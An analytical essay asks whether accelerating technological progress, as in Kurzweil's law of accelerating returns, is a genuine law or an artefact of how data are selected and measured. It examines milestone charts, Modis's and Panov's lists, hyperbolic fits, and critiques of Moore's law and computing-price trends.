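# Is accelerating technological progress a law or an artefact of search?

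## What is claimed, and what else could produce the same curve

Accelerating technological progress is the idea that technology improves at a rising rate. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. By 1909, as Fisher and Severini recount in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), he expected the pace of progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "singularity", a point past which human affairs could not continue as before. The best-known modern version is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which holds that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up because the products of each stage help to make the next.

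Kurzweil's main example is computing. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots the calculating speed that $1,000 bought in 49 machines of the twentieth century. He found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi later disputed this. The change of pace matters because, over sixteen years, a quantity grows about 40-fold if it doubles every three years and 256-fold if it doubles every two.

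Computing may have sped up because computers help to design better computers, or because far more engineers and money went into computers in 1966 than into calculating machines in 1910. The chart does not plot either engineers or money, so the curve might be an artefact, meaning a pattern that comes from how someone selected, measured or plotted the data, or from some process other than the one claimed.

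### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil applies the law to biological evolution as well as technology. He argues that each stage of an evolutionary process uses methods produced by the previous stage, and that better methods make it faster. As the process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it. This adds a second level of growth, in which "the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially".

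The thesis allows for limits to any single technique. Kurzweil uses the word "paradigm" for one approach to a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, starting slowly, climbing steeply and then levelling off. A new paradigm takes over when the old one reaches its limits, so the overall curve keeps climbing. Kurzweil counts five paradigms in computing, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits.

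Much depends on a successor arriving in time. Kurzweil expects one because he thinks that each stage supplies stronger tools and that human ingenuity and changing markets keep supplying variety, but he relies mostly on the record of past successions. The forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks the whole climb may be the middle of one larger S-curve. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil replies that he and Modis disagree only about how long the levelling-off will take.

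In Kurzweil's own equations, a fixed budget gives steady exponential growth, and the growth rate rises only if spending on computing grows as well.

### The search account

On the rival account, engineers' ordinary search for better designs can produce exponential improvement without any law of history. Engineers try new designs, or new combinations of old ones, keep those that work better, and try again. Gains multiply when a better part raises performance by a percentage rather than a fixed amount, and every new idea gives designers more to draw on. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) simulated invention as the combination of existing ideas and obtained exponential improvement, at a rate that depended at least partly on how a technology's components interact.

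A search also uses up its easy finds. The economist Charles Jones built this into a growth equation in 1995, which Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of feedback in research, writes as

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for duplicated work, which means that twice as many researchers find less than twice as much. The exponent β, above zero, allows for ideas getting harder to find as A rises.

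If L is fixed, the yearly percentage gain in A shrinks. If L grows by a steady percentage n each year, growth in technology settles at λn/β per year. With λ = 1, β = 2 and a research workforce that grows 6% a year, technology improves 3% a year for as long as the workforce keeps growing at that rate. A chart of A against time would look regular and would not show the growing workforce behind it. If the workforce grew at a rising rate, technology would speed up too. This is the strongest form of the search account, because it reproduces both the steady curve and the accelerating one even though each new idea takes more research than the last.

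The two accounts overlap, since a search can contain real feedback. "Science builds taller and taller ladders", an article on the economics site VoxEU, responds to the fear that the easy discoveries have all been made by arguing that better instruments let researchers look in places they could not reach before. This amounts to allowing a negative β in Jones's equation. Existing technology then helps the search more than exhaustion hurts it, and growth speeds up even with a fixed number of researchers. Caminati (2003), in *Knowledge Growth, Complexity and the Returns to R&D*, adds that research changes the size and complexity of the space left to search, and critically examines attempts to find foundations for fixed "laws of returns" to research.

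Kurzweil agrees that effort has grown, but he treats the growth as part of the process, because cheaper computing attracts more money. A critic can answer that governments and firms set those budgets and might have set them differently. The disagreement is therefore about the sign of β and how technology would have progressed if L had followed another path.

### Four kinds of growth

"Exponential" and "accelerating" often serve as loose words for "fast". Here they have fixed meanings.

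- Linear growth adds the same amount every year: y = a + bt.
- Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year: y = y₀ · e^(kt). The doubling time, which is the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate, stays at ln 2 / k, or about 0.69/k.
- Double exponential growth is growth in which the logarithm of y, apart from a constant, grows exponentially: ln y = c + e^(h + mt).
- Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date T: y = y₀ · (1 − t/T)^(−p), with p above zero.

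Double exponential and hyperbolic growth are both superexponential, meaning that the yearly percentage rate itself rises and doubling times shrink.

The feedback equation dy/dt = k · y^r gives linear growth when r = 0, exponential growth when r = 1 and hyperbolic growth when r is above 1. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes the same threshold in models of how knowledge grows. Double exponential growth comes instead from dy/dt = y · ln y, as Forethought shows. It outgrows every exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time. Few people expect a real technology to reach infinity. Sandberg notes that a hyperbolic formula can describe a process well for a time, then fail as it nears T, the date when the formula reaches infinity, because factors outside the model take over.

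All four quantities in the table below start at 1 with a doubling time of ten years. Each cell gives the value and, in brackets, the doubling time in years at that date.

| Growth | Formula | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + 0.0693t | 1 (10) | 1.7 (17) | 2.4 (24) | 3.1 (31) | 3.8 (38) |
| Exponential | 2^(t/10) | 1 (10) | 2 (10) | 4 (10) | 8 (10) | 16 (10) |
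| Double exponential | e^(2 · 2^(t/20) − 2) | 1 (10) | 2.3 (7.1) | 7.4 (5) | 39 (3.5) | 403 (2.5) |
| Hyperbolic | (1 − t/40)^(−2.77) | 1 (10) | 2.2 (7.5) | 6.8 (5) | 47 (2.5) | infinite (0) |

For thirty years the double exponential and the hyperbola stay close enough that noise in real data could hide the difference. Ten years later the double exponential has reached 403 and the hyperbola has no finite value. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) met the same difficulty with real records in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, and called goodness of fit alone "a dangerous criterion" for choosing a formula.

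Two other shapes can be mistaken for these. One is a pair of exponentials joined at a breakpoint, a date at which the fitted trend changes slope. Plotted over a long enough period, it looks like smooth acceleration. The other is logistic growth, the usual formula for an S-curve, dy/dt = r · (K − y) · y, where K is a ceiling. While y is small compared with K, the curve is almost exactly exponential, so it is very hard to estimate K from early data.

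### Straight lines on logarithmic plots

On a logarithmic plot, the step from 1 to 10 on the vertical axis is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Taking the logarithm of the exponential formula gives ln y = ln y₀ + kt, a straight line with slope k, so a straight line on such a plot means constant percentage growth. Acceleration in the sense of Kurzweil's stronger claim would bend the line upward.

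People mistake constant percentage growth for a rising growth rate because it does speed up in absolute terms. The computer scientist Jim Gray gave an example in *What Next?* (1999). If total data storage doubles every 18 months, the next 18 months will add as much as everyone has built in all of history. The same would have been true 18 months earlier, and 18 months before that, so it doesn't mark a break with the past.

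Kurzweil's essay contains both claims, and they are easy to confuse. On its own, the statement that the rate of progress doubles every decade describes ordinary exponential growth, because a quantity whose yearly gain doubles every ten years soon doubles every ten years itself. The claim about computing is stronger. Kurzweil reports that he plotted his 49 machines on a logarithmic scale and did not get the straight line that exponential growth would give, so the bend needs explaining.

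### What "lawlike" would require

A pattern can hold without exception and still not be a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* gives two examples that philosophers often compare: no gold sphere is a mile across, and no uranium sphere is a mile across. Both statements are true, but nothing prevents a gold sphere from being that large, whereas a uranium sphere would set off a chain reaction long before it reached that size.

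Karl Popper used a similar distinction between laws and trends to criticize theories of history. He argued that a trend depends on conditions and can stop or reverse when they change, so it cannot support a prediction by itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, his example of a trend that people mistake for a law was technical progress. His argument need not rule out every law of technology. Galileo's rule for falling bodies holds only on Earth and still counts as a law, so a regularity confined to industrial societies might also count as one if it held through enough changes within them.

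To do so, it would first need a stated mechanism whose parts someone can check separately from the curve. "Technology builds on technology" is too weak because, depending on β and on the growth of effort, it is compatible with growth that slows, holds steady or explodes. A proponent has to say how strong the feedback is and what would weaken it.

The pattern must also hold outside the years used to fit it. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, note that success in extending a trend depends on picking a suitable curve, and the table above shows that the fitted years may be of little help in choosing one. Better evidence comes from a hindcast, a forecast made from the data available at a past date and scored against what followed. Sceptics' forecasts need this test as much as enthusiasts' do. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and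 expected users to level off at about 72%. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at around 92% and still rising.

Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on how it is measured. Elo chess ratings are logarithmic, so a fixed gain in Elo multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor. Forethought points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, and so exponentially in their odds against an opponent of fixed strength. Both scales are reasonable. In Gray's field, hardware doubled every 18 months but the scientific literature doubled only every five years. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024) uses another measure and argues that there is no exponential growth at all. A law should hold under other reasonable measures, or its defenders should explain why theirs is the right one. The claim that growth reaches infinity at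 a finite date depends less on the choice of scale than the claim that growth is speeding up, because if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the law support claims about what would have happened had research effort been different. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), an investor's blog post, makes an argument of this kind. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and the post extends the name to the whole century of computing. It argues that the pace must be independent of the economy because neither the Depression nor the world wars changed the long-term course. This inference is weak, since a slump in computer firms' profits need not mean less research, and war brought public money into computing. The premise is also open to doubt. Nagy and colleagues cite the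 economist William Nordhaus, whose measures of computer speed showed a major break in trend around World War II.

Time and effort are also hard to tell apart in principle. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. If cumulative production doubles every five years and each doubling cuts cost by 20%, cost falls 20% every five years, so it can be plotted equally well against time or cumulative production. Production of many goods does grow exponentially like this. Devendra Sahal pointed out the equivalence in 1979, according to Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply Beyond Transistors*. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) nonetheless treats Moore's law as independent, over the long term, of effort variables such as the number of patents, though a patent count is a crude measure of the people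 and money involved.

### Four sources of artefact

A curve can fail these requirements and still look lawlike, for any of the following reasons.

- Selection of data: a record series, which keeps only the observations that beat all earlier ones, can never turn downward, and a sample that leaves out stagnant technologies will make improvement look universal.
- Choice of measure: the same run of machines can give a straight line on one scale and a rising curve on another.
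- Chance in a drifting series: in a random walk with drift, which moves each year by an average amount plus a shock whose effect is permanent, a few lucky years can look like a lasting change of pace.
- Unmeasured growth in effort: when the people, money or computing power behind a search grow unrecorded, a chart against time makes their contribution look like the work of time alone.

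## Milestones from the origin of life to the computer

The longest record Kurzweil offers for his law is a list of turning points in biology and technology. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) plots them in a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event, both on logarithmic scales. The points run down a nearly straight line from the origin of life to the computer. The gaps shrink from several thousand years between agriculture and the wheel to a few decades between the telephone and the computer.

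A critic can object that Kurzweil chose the events. His source notes, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, cite fossil studies, reference works and a computer museum's timeline, but give no dates for the events. A second chart plots fifteen lists of events on the same axes. Their compilers include the astronomer Carl Sagan, the American Museum of Natural History, *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Paul Boyer, a Nobel laureate in chemistry.

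All fifteen lists came through Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil. Modis collected thirteen of them in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), the last of which was his own. A reviewer of that paper gave him the fourteenth, by Richard Coren. The fifteenth is Modis's average of the first thirteen.

### How Modis turned dates into forecasts

Modis wanted to measure the growth of complexity, for which no agreed measure exists. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all major milestones are equally important, which gives

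ΔC = I / ΔT

Here ΔC is the added complexity, I is the importance common to all milestones and ΔT is the gap to the next milestone. A milestone followed by a 50-year gap therefore adds twice as much complexity as one followed by a 100-year gap. The calculation uses no information about the events except their dates.

His first list came from a brainstorming session with colleagues, and critics said the choice could be biased. He therefore gathered outside lists, bringing the total to 302 dates including his own. He sorted these into time buckets that lengthen with age on a logarithmic scale, choosing the widths so that each bucket caught one cluster of dates. The clusters became 28 "canonical" milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet. This step helps produce a regular result, because buckets that widen in proportion to age tend to yield milestones whose spacing also widens in proportion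 to age.

Modis fitted two curves to the added complexity, plotting it against each milestone's number in the sequence rather than its date. In the exponential fit, each gap between milestones is about 47% as long as the one before. Gaps that shrink by a constant ratio add up to a finite total, so this curve is exponential in milestone number but hyperbolic in calendar time. The next gaps would be 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years, and so on, with all future milestones occurring in less than 26 years. Modis observed that, under this fit, anyone still alive in 2026 would have witnessed all the change that can ever happen.

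The other fit used the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of a logistic. It put the fastest change at about 1990 and the next milestones at about 2038, 2083 and 2152.

Modis preferred the logistic, partly because it fitted better, at a "confidence level" of 70% against 30%. Each percentage is the chance that a correct curve would miss the data by at least as much as this one did, not the probability that the curve is right, so the data rule out neither. The result also depends heavily on the final gap, the 45 years between the cluster of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy and the arrival of the Internet. The exponential fit predicts about 29 years for that gap. Modis supplied both milestones himself, since the outside lists hardly covered the twentieth century. If he had added the microprocessor, from the early 1970s, he would have cut the gap in half.

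### The forecasts against the record

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) restated the forecasts as calendar years. The exponential fit gave milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 there would be one every six days, and change would become infinite within a year after that. The logistic fit gave milestones in 2033, 2078 and 2146.

In a later update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reported that the first three milestones on the exponential schedule had not appeared. People could dispute this by nominating the smartphone or a breakthrough in machine learning. But the schedule also called for an endless series of milestones by 2023, which no choice of events could supply, so the exponential forecast failed.

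The logistic forecast also did badly by Modis's own later count. The update had suggested that the milestone due around 2033 might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis instead counts AI as a milestone that has already arrived, comparable to the Internet. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), he dates it to 2023, ten to fifteen years ahead of the logistic schedule.

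That date also weakens the claim that change peaked around 1990. In the 2026 list, the transistor cluster comes 46 years after modern physics, the Internet another 46 years later, and AI only 28 years after the Internet. By Modis's formula, a shorter gap means more added complexity, so growth sped up after 1995. His new logistic fit moves the peak to between the Internet and AI and puts the next milestone at about 2050. Because the peak is so close to the end of the data, adding one more milestone can shift it by decades.

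### Why the points fall on a line

If events happened 10⁹, 10⁸, 10⁷ and 10⁶ years ago, and so on, the first gap would be 900 million years, the second 90 million and the third 9 million. Each gap would be 0.9 times the age of the event that starts it, so plotting gap against age on logarithmic axes would give an exactly straight line.

The same holds for other spacings. If each event is r times as old as the one before it, then

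gap = (1 − r) · age, and so log(gap) = log(age) + log(1 − r)

This is a line with slope 1 for any constant r. Changing r from 0.1 to 0.7 lowers the line by a factor of three, which is hardly visible on a chart that spans a factor of a billion or more. No point can lie above the diagonal, because the next event on the list must have happened before the present. A point falls far below the diagonal only where old events on the list are close together.

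Modis's canonical milestones behave like the imaginary list. The table gives seven of them.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Gap divided by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| First multicellular life | 1,000,000,000 | 570,000,000 | 0.57 |
| Asteroid collision, first primates | 54,600,000 | 26,100,000 | 0.48 |
| First stone tools | 2,200,000 | 1,645,000 | 0.75 |
| Rock art | 35,800 | 16,600 | 0.46 |
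| The wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 0.50 |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 | 0.56 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |

Across the whole canonical list the ratio stays between about 0.34 and 0.90, while the ages shrink by a factor of three billion.

A steady history can produce such a list. Suppose that one noteworthy event has happened every year since life began, and that a compiler includes an event A years old with probability 2/A. The list then has about one event per 50 years around a century ago, one per 5,000 years around 10,000 years ago, and one per 50 million years around 100 million years ago. The chart shows a steep acceleration even though the true rate never changed.

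We should expect lists to thin out further back in time, because fossils and documents disappear and compilers know the recent past in finer detail. Many of the lists also follow the line of human descent, so their old entries are whole groups of animals, such as the first vertebrates, while their recent entries are single species of early human and then single inventions. This tendency to overcount recent events is called recency bias. Modis granted in 2012 that it "by itself would suffice to explain" the pattern. Someone had just told him that Facebook belonged on the list, and he doubted that people a thousand years from now would agree, but his 2026 list includes social media in the same milestone as AI.

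Sagan's list shows how much a list's format can determine the spacing of its entries. His Cosmic Calendar compresses the history of the universe into one year, so one second represents roughly 475 years. Between 4,800 and 500 years ago, his entries are 400 to 500 years apart, about one per second, with no acceleration. Modis attributes this to the calendar format, and is surely right. But Modis's own buckets also impose a spacing, which happens to favour a straight line.

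The grouping of events also affects the trend at the earliest end of the timeline. Modis's own list puts the Big Bang, quarks, protons and the first atoms into a single milestone. In standard cosmology, quarks and protons formed within a fraction of a second and atoms took hundreds of thousands of years, so listing these events separately would show a slowdown. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, treats the early universe as a separate pattern in which development decelerates.

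### Redrawing the chart at an earlier date

Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before he published it. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay in The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that the line would have converged on whatever time the chart was drawn, whether that was 1800, when radio was new, or when the first cities appeared.

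Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension invalid because a logarithmic axis of time before the present cannot show the future. In his view, the chart shows only that change accelerated in the past. He forecasts from charts with an ordinary time axis, such as one of how long new communication technologies took to reach mass use. His date for the singularity does not depend on the milestones either. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* traces the year 2045 mainly to extrapolated computer hardware, combined with a guess about how much computation it would take to transform society.

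This disposes of Drum's weekly inventions but not of recency bias, which could have produced the past acceleration that Kurzweil still claims.

Kelly's argument depends on an unstated condition, that a compiler in 1800 would have added recent events that later compilers dropped. Without such additions, Modis's list, cut off at 1800, does not converge on that date. Its last three complete gaps are 997, 901 and 314 years, and its final entry is the Industrial Revolution. Such additions seem likely, but only lists from that time could show them. Henry Adams's forecast for 2025 offers only partial support. It failed, but the date lay more than a century ahead of him, so his curve did not converge on his own time.

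### Agreement between lists

Lists from different fields all slope the same way, and Modis cites this agreement in his defence against the charge of bias. Part of the agreement, however, comes from his method, because he rescaled the lists so that each would contribute the same total complexity over the same period.

The lists also overlap. Two of them come from the published proceedings of one 1991 symposium. Modis assigned the exact dates in the lists from Sagan, the museum and Boyer. In 2012 he counted only twelve of the fifteen as independent and called some of the data weak, including a biology professor's course material from the Internet. The overlap matters most for the twentieth century, where the canonical milestones of 50 and 5 years ago rest on his judgement alone. Those two points largely decide whether the curve seems about to explode or to level off.

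The Russian physicist Alexander Panov's list of "biospheric revolutions", which runs from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991, provides a better check. Panov compiled it at almost the same time as Modis compiled his, without knowing of Modis's work. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, compared the two lists and found that they had no source in common. Of Panov's thirty sources, eighteen were Russian works and nine were Russian translations. The lists match in both name and date for only one event, the origin of life, yet they give almost the same curve.

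So neither copying nor one man's taste explains the pattern, but a bias that everyone shares still could. Although the two men used different sources, both looked back from about the year 2000 on the same eroded fossil record. The poor match between their events fits the recency account rather well, because on that account the slope depends on how quickly entries thin out with age and hardly at all on which entries survive. Real acceleration would give the same result if two people with different interests sampled it.

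### Fits that leave the end date free

Panov changed the method as well as the list. Instead of plotting each gap against time before the present, he plotted the rate of events, which is one divided by the gap, against calendar time. Korotayev then fitted both lists with

y = C / (T − t)^β

where y is the number of milestones per year, t is the date and T is the date at which the rate becomes infinite. The calculation chooses T, so the curve no longer has to converge on the present.

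Korotayev found T = 2029, β = 1.003 and C = 2.054 for Modis's list, and T = 2027, β = 1.01 and C = 1.886 for Panov's. Each curve accounts for about 99.9% of the variation. Because β is so close to 1, both curves are simple hyperbolas, and the doubling time of the rate is half the time left until T. On the curve for Modis's list, this doubling time was 1,000 years in 29 CE, 100 years in 1829 and 14 years in 2001.

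This corrects Kurzweil's report that the rate doubles every decade. His figure is close to the hyperbola's for 2001, but it cannot have held for long. If it had, the rate 500 years earlier would have been about 10¹⁵ times lower, too low to allow for the Renaissance.

Leaving T free only partly answers Kelly. The fit could in principle have given an end date of 1700 or 2500, but it gave one about 25 years after the compilers did their work. Almost none of the data help determine T, however. Moving the end date from 2029 to 2000 changes the age of a million-year-old event by 0.003%, so the date depends on the last few milestones, not on the near-perfect fit over billions of years. If C stays at 2.054, the gap after the Renaissance implies an end date of 2106, the gap after the Industrial Revolution 2032, the gap after modern physics 2003 and the gap after the transistor cluster 2042.

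Recency bias can also account for the delay. If compilers are reluctant to include very recent events, and include an event of age A with probability 2/(A + 29), a history with a steady rate of events, viewed from 2000, produces a curve that ends in 2029. The end date also depends on the method. Panov's own calculation, first presented in November 2003, put it at 2004, very close to what Kelly would have expected.

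Events since then provide a test that does not depend on the fit to the past. Korotayev's formula for Modis's list, extended beyond the Internet, puts further milestones at about 2012, 2020, 2024 and late 2026. Modis's newer list has one milestone in that period, AI in 2023. An enthusiast could divide the recent history of AI into several milestones, because the method has no rule against it. Korotayev takes the end date as a sign that growth is about to slow, not explode, much as world population left its hyperbolic path in the early 1970s.

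### Counting inventions instead

Researchers who count many inventions over a few centuries avoid some of these problems. They can compare equal periods, and the records do not span billions of years. The usual tool is Poisson regression, which treats the number of inventions in a year as a random count around an expected value. That value can follow a trend such as

λ(t) = e^(a + bt + ct²)

The rate is steady if b and c are both zero, grows exponentially if only b is positive, and grows superexponentially if c is positive. The method also allows for chance, since a process that averages ten inventions per decade will often produce seven in one decade and thirteen in the next even when the underlying rate is constant.

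In *Breaking the Waves*, Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen (2003) used Poisson regression to test a theory that goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. In this theory, basic innovations, the major inventions that open up new industries, arrive in clusters and set off long waves of growth. The yearly counts varied more than a pure Poisson process allows, but they found no support for the stronger forms of clustering and concluded that earlier writers had overstated the evidence. They were not testing Kurzweil's law, but their result is a reason for caution about inferring a change of pace from a few crowded decades, as the last three gaps on Modis's list might tempt a reader to do.

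Jonathan Huebner, a US Navy physicist, reached the opposite conclusion to Kurzweil. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), he took about 7,200 events from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. Innovation per person peaked in 1873 and then fell. He fitted a curve with a ceiling and estimated that technology had already reached 85% of its economic limit.

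Much of that fall comes from dividing by population. World population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so a constant number of inventions per year would have lowered the per-person rate by more than three quarters. Huebner's result is evidence that each invention now takes more people, not that inventions have become rarer. His list may also undercount the last few decades, because historians need time to see what mattered, though this could hardly explain a peak as early as 1873.

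The futurist John Smart replied in the same journal that innovation increasingly happens where historians do not look for it, inside machines and automated processes, and that users notice only that a product works better. This is plausible, since a new computer chip contains many improvements that no history book will list. But if visible events no longer track innovation, their crowding towards the present on the milestone chart is poor evidence that innovation has sped up.

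## A century of computing per dollar

Critics can test Kurzweil's chart of 49 machines more thoroughly than his milestones, because he drew from it a formula that predicts a number for every later year. He published the formula in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, with a derivation of why computing should speed up. The derivation rests on an assumption about spending that we can compare with the historical record, and the formula predicts how much computing $1,000 would buy in 2023.

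### Where the second exponential comes from

The derivation uses W for the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and V for the speed of computation per unit of cost. Kurzweil assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge:

V = c₁W

He also assumes that faster computers add to knowledge at a proportionally faster rate:

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, and the solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). This is ordinary exponential growth. In this model, computers help people design better computers, as the law of accelerating returns requires, but the doubling time is constant.

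To get the upward bend in his data, Kurzweil adds N, the resources that people devote to computing, and assumes that they grow exponentially:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

Knowledge now grows in proportion to resources as well as speed, so

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) · W

and the solution is a double exponential:

W = W₀ · exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) · e^(c₄t)]

The percentage growth rate of W at any moment is c₁c₂N, so it is proportional to the budget, N. Kurzweil makes N depend only on the date, which means he assumes the extra acceleration rather than deriving it.

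Kurzweil attributes the rising budget to better technology, which enlarges the economy and leaves more to spend on computers. But his equations omit that link. If N grows in proportion to W, the equation becomes dW/dt = kW², which gives hyperbolic rather than double exponential growth. Kurzweil considers W² but prefers the double exponential because matter and energy appear to be finite and because it matches the trends to date. Both reasons are sensible, but they mean he chose the curve to suit the data and did not derive it from the feedback.

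Kurzweil gives a second derivation that leaves out the budget. He treats knowledge like a communications network and assumes that the value of a network with n members is proportional to n log n. This gives dW/dt = W + W ln W, which is again a double exponential. Robert Metcalfe had proposed that a network's value grows as n², which Kurzweil considers an overstatement. Metcalfe's rule would put W² into the equation and make knowledge infinite in a finite time. The predicted type of growth therefore depends on which rule of thumb about networks one applies to knowledge of computer design, and Kurzweil has no measurements of that knowledge to decide between them.

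The budget assumption is easier to check. Kurzweil's fitted formula is

S = 10^(6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

where S is calculations per second per $1,000. The percentage growth rate in this formula rises 3.4-fold over a century. According to the derivation, N must then also have risen 3.4-fold, or about 1.2% a year.

Actual resources grew far faster than Kurzweil's formula allows. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) put computers, software and office equipment at 0.1% of the total capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000. The share alone rose 23-fold, and the capital stock was growing as well. Kurzweil's formula allows N only to double over the same 55 years. Capital in use is an imperfect measure of what people spend on improving computers, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than ten to account for the difference.

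If resources rose more than 20-fold while the growth rate doubled, each extra dollar added less to the growth rate than the one before. This is what the search account predicts when β is above zero and ideas get harder to find. Kurzweil's curve can still be an accurate description, but his equations do not explain it unless he adds diminishing returns.

### Tuomi on transistors

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Tuomi questioned whether there was any regular growth to explain. He argued that Moore's law had never described the chip industry accurately.

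Part of his case is that the law kept changing. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, counted the components on the chip with the lowest cost per component. He found that the number had doubled every year and predicted 65,000 components by 1975. In 1975 he counted components on the most complex chips instead and expected future doublings to take two years. To show that his earlier prediction had held up, he used a memory device that stored 16,384 bits, but treated it as having 64,000 components. The popular version, a doubling every 18 months, did not come from Moore, who later said, "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years".

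Tuomi then plotted the number of transistors on Intel's microprocessors. The growth rate fell, from a doubling about every 22 months in the first decade after 1971 to one about every 33 months after the 80386 family appeared, and one about every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families.

Tuomi's endpoints are Intel's first microprocessor, which had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4, which had 42 million in 2000. Between them, the count doubled every 24 or 25 months on average. Over this increase of almost 19,000-fold, the two-year rule is off by about a quarter and the 18-month rule by a factor of more than 30. Tuomi showed that the pace was irregular and that people were quoting the wrong rule, but Moore's 1975 rule of a doubling every two years was fairly accurate as a long-run average.

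The late jump to 42 million also raises the question of which transistors to count. Most of them were cache, a small fast memory that had previously sat on separate chips. In June 1998 Intel's 300 MHz Celeron had 7.5 million transistors, and a couple of months later a version with built-in cache had 19 million. Tuomi saw this as Intel returning to the memory business. A buyer could reply that moving the cache onto the processor made the computer faster, which is what matters to users.

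The choice of dates can also make many irregular trends look steady. The 16-kilobit memory chip was available in 1976, but its sales peaked around 1983, and either year is a defensible date for it. Under the two-year rule, seven years is three and a half doublings, or a factor of 11.

Kurzweil's main claim is a law about how much computation a dollar buys, by any method. He regards Moore's law as describing just one paradigm, the integrated circuit, so slower growth in transistor counts would matter to his claim only if computing per dollar slowed as well.

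### Tuomi on prices, and an error in his arithmetic

Tuomi also examined prices, which are hard to compare over time because a $1,000 computer today is a different product from a $1,000 computer five years ago. Economists therefore estimate what buyers pay for each feature, such as memory or processor speed, and calculate how the price of a fixed set of features would have changed. Tuomi reviewed such studies and found that these adjusted prices mostly fell by 20% to 30% a year up to around 1990. He concluded that prices had not halved every 18 months, either then or later.

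He continued the argument in 2003 with a second paper, *Kurzweil, Moore, and Accelerating Change*. In reply, Kurzweil pointed out a mistake in converting yearly price falls to halving times. Prices that fall 32% a year halve in about 22 months, not 30.

Kurzweil was right, and the same mistake appears throughout Tuomi's 2002 paper. A price that falls 41% a year halves in about 16 months. Tuomi gives 24 months, which is how long a quantity *growing* by 41% a year takes to double. The table corrects his figures for personal computers. The first three rows use estimates by Ernst Berndt and colleagues for desktop machines, and the last uses an estimate by Ariel Pakes.

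| Period | Yearly fall in quality-adjusted price | Halving time according to Tuomi | Correct halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| 1995–2000 | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

The correction reverses one of Tuomi's conclusions, since Berndt's figures show that desktop prices halved in less than 18 months in the late 1990s. The first three rows also show prices falling faster over time, which supports Kurzweil's argument. Tuomi had noticed this acceleration and suggested that easy consumer credit and funding for technology firms might explain some of it.

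Tuomi also inferred that economists did not know how to measure quality-adjusted prices, and Pakes's row makes that hard to dispute. Two careful methods give halving times of 16 and 45 months for nearly the same years, and other methods showed prices rising.

Nordhaus explains some of the spread. In late 2005 an Intel processor cost $218 and the Dell computer containing it cost $809. The other $591 paid for disk drives, the case, software and assembly, whose prices fall more slowly than the price of calculation. Nordhaus measured calculation alone and found that its cost fell 50% to 58% a year, depending on the period, while one official American index showed computer prices falling 23% a year. (His rates are logarithmic, so a 50% rate halves the cost in 17 months.) Kurzweil also measures calculation alone, so Nordhaus's series is a fairer test of Kurzweil's chart than the official index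 is.

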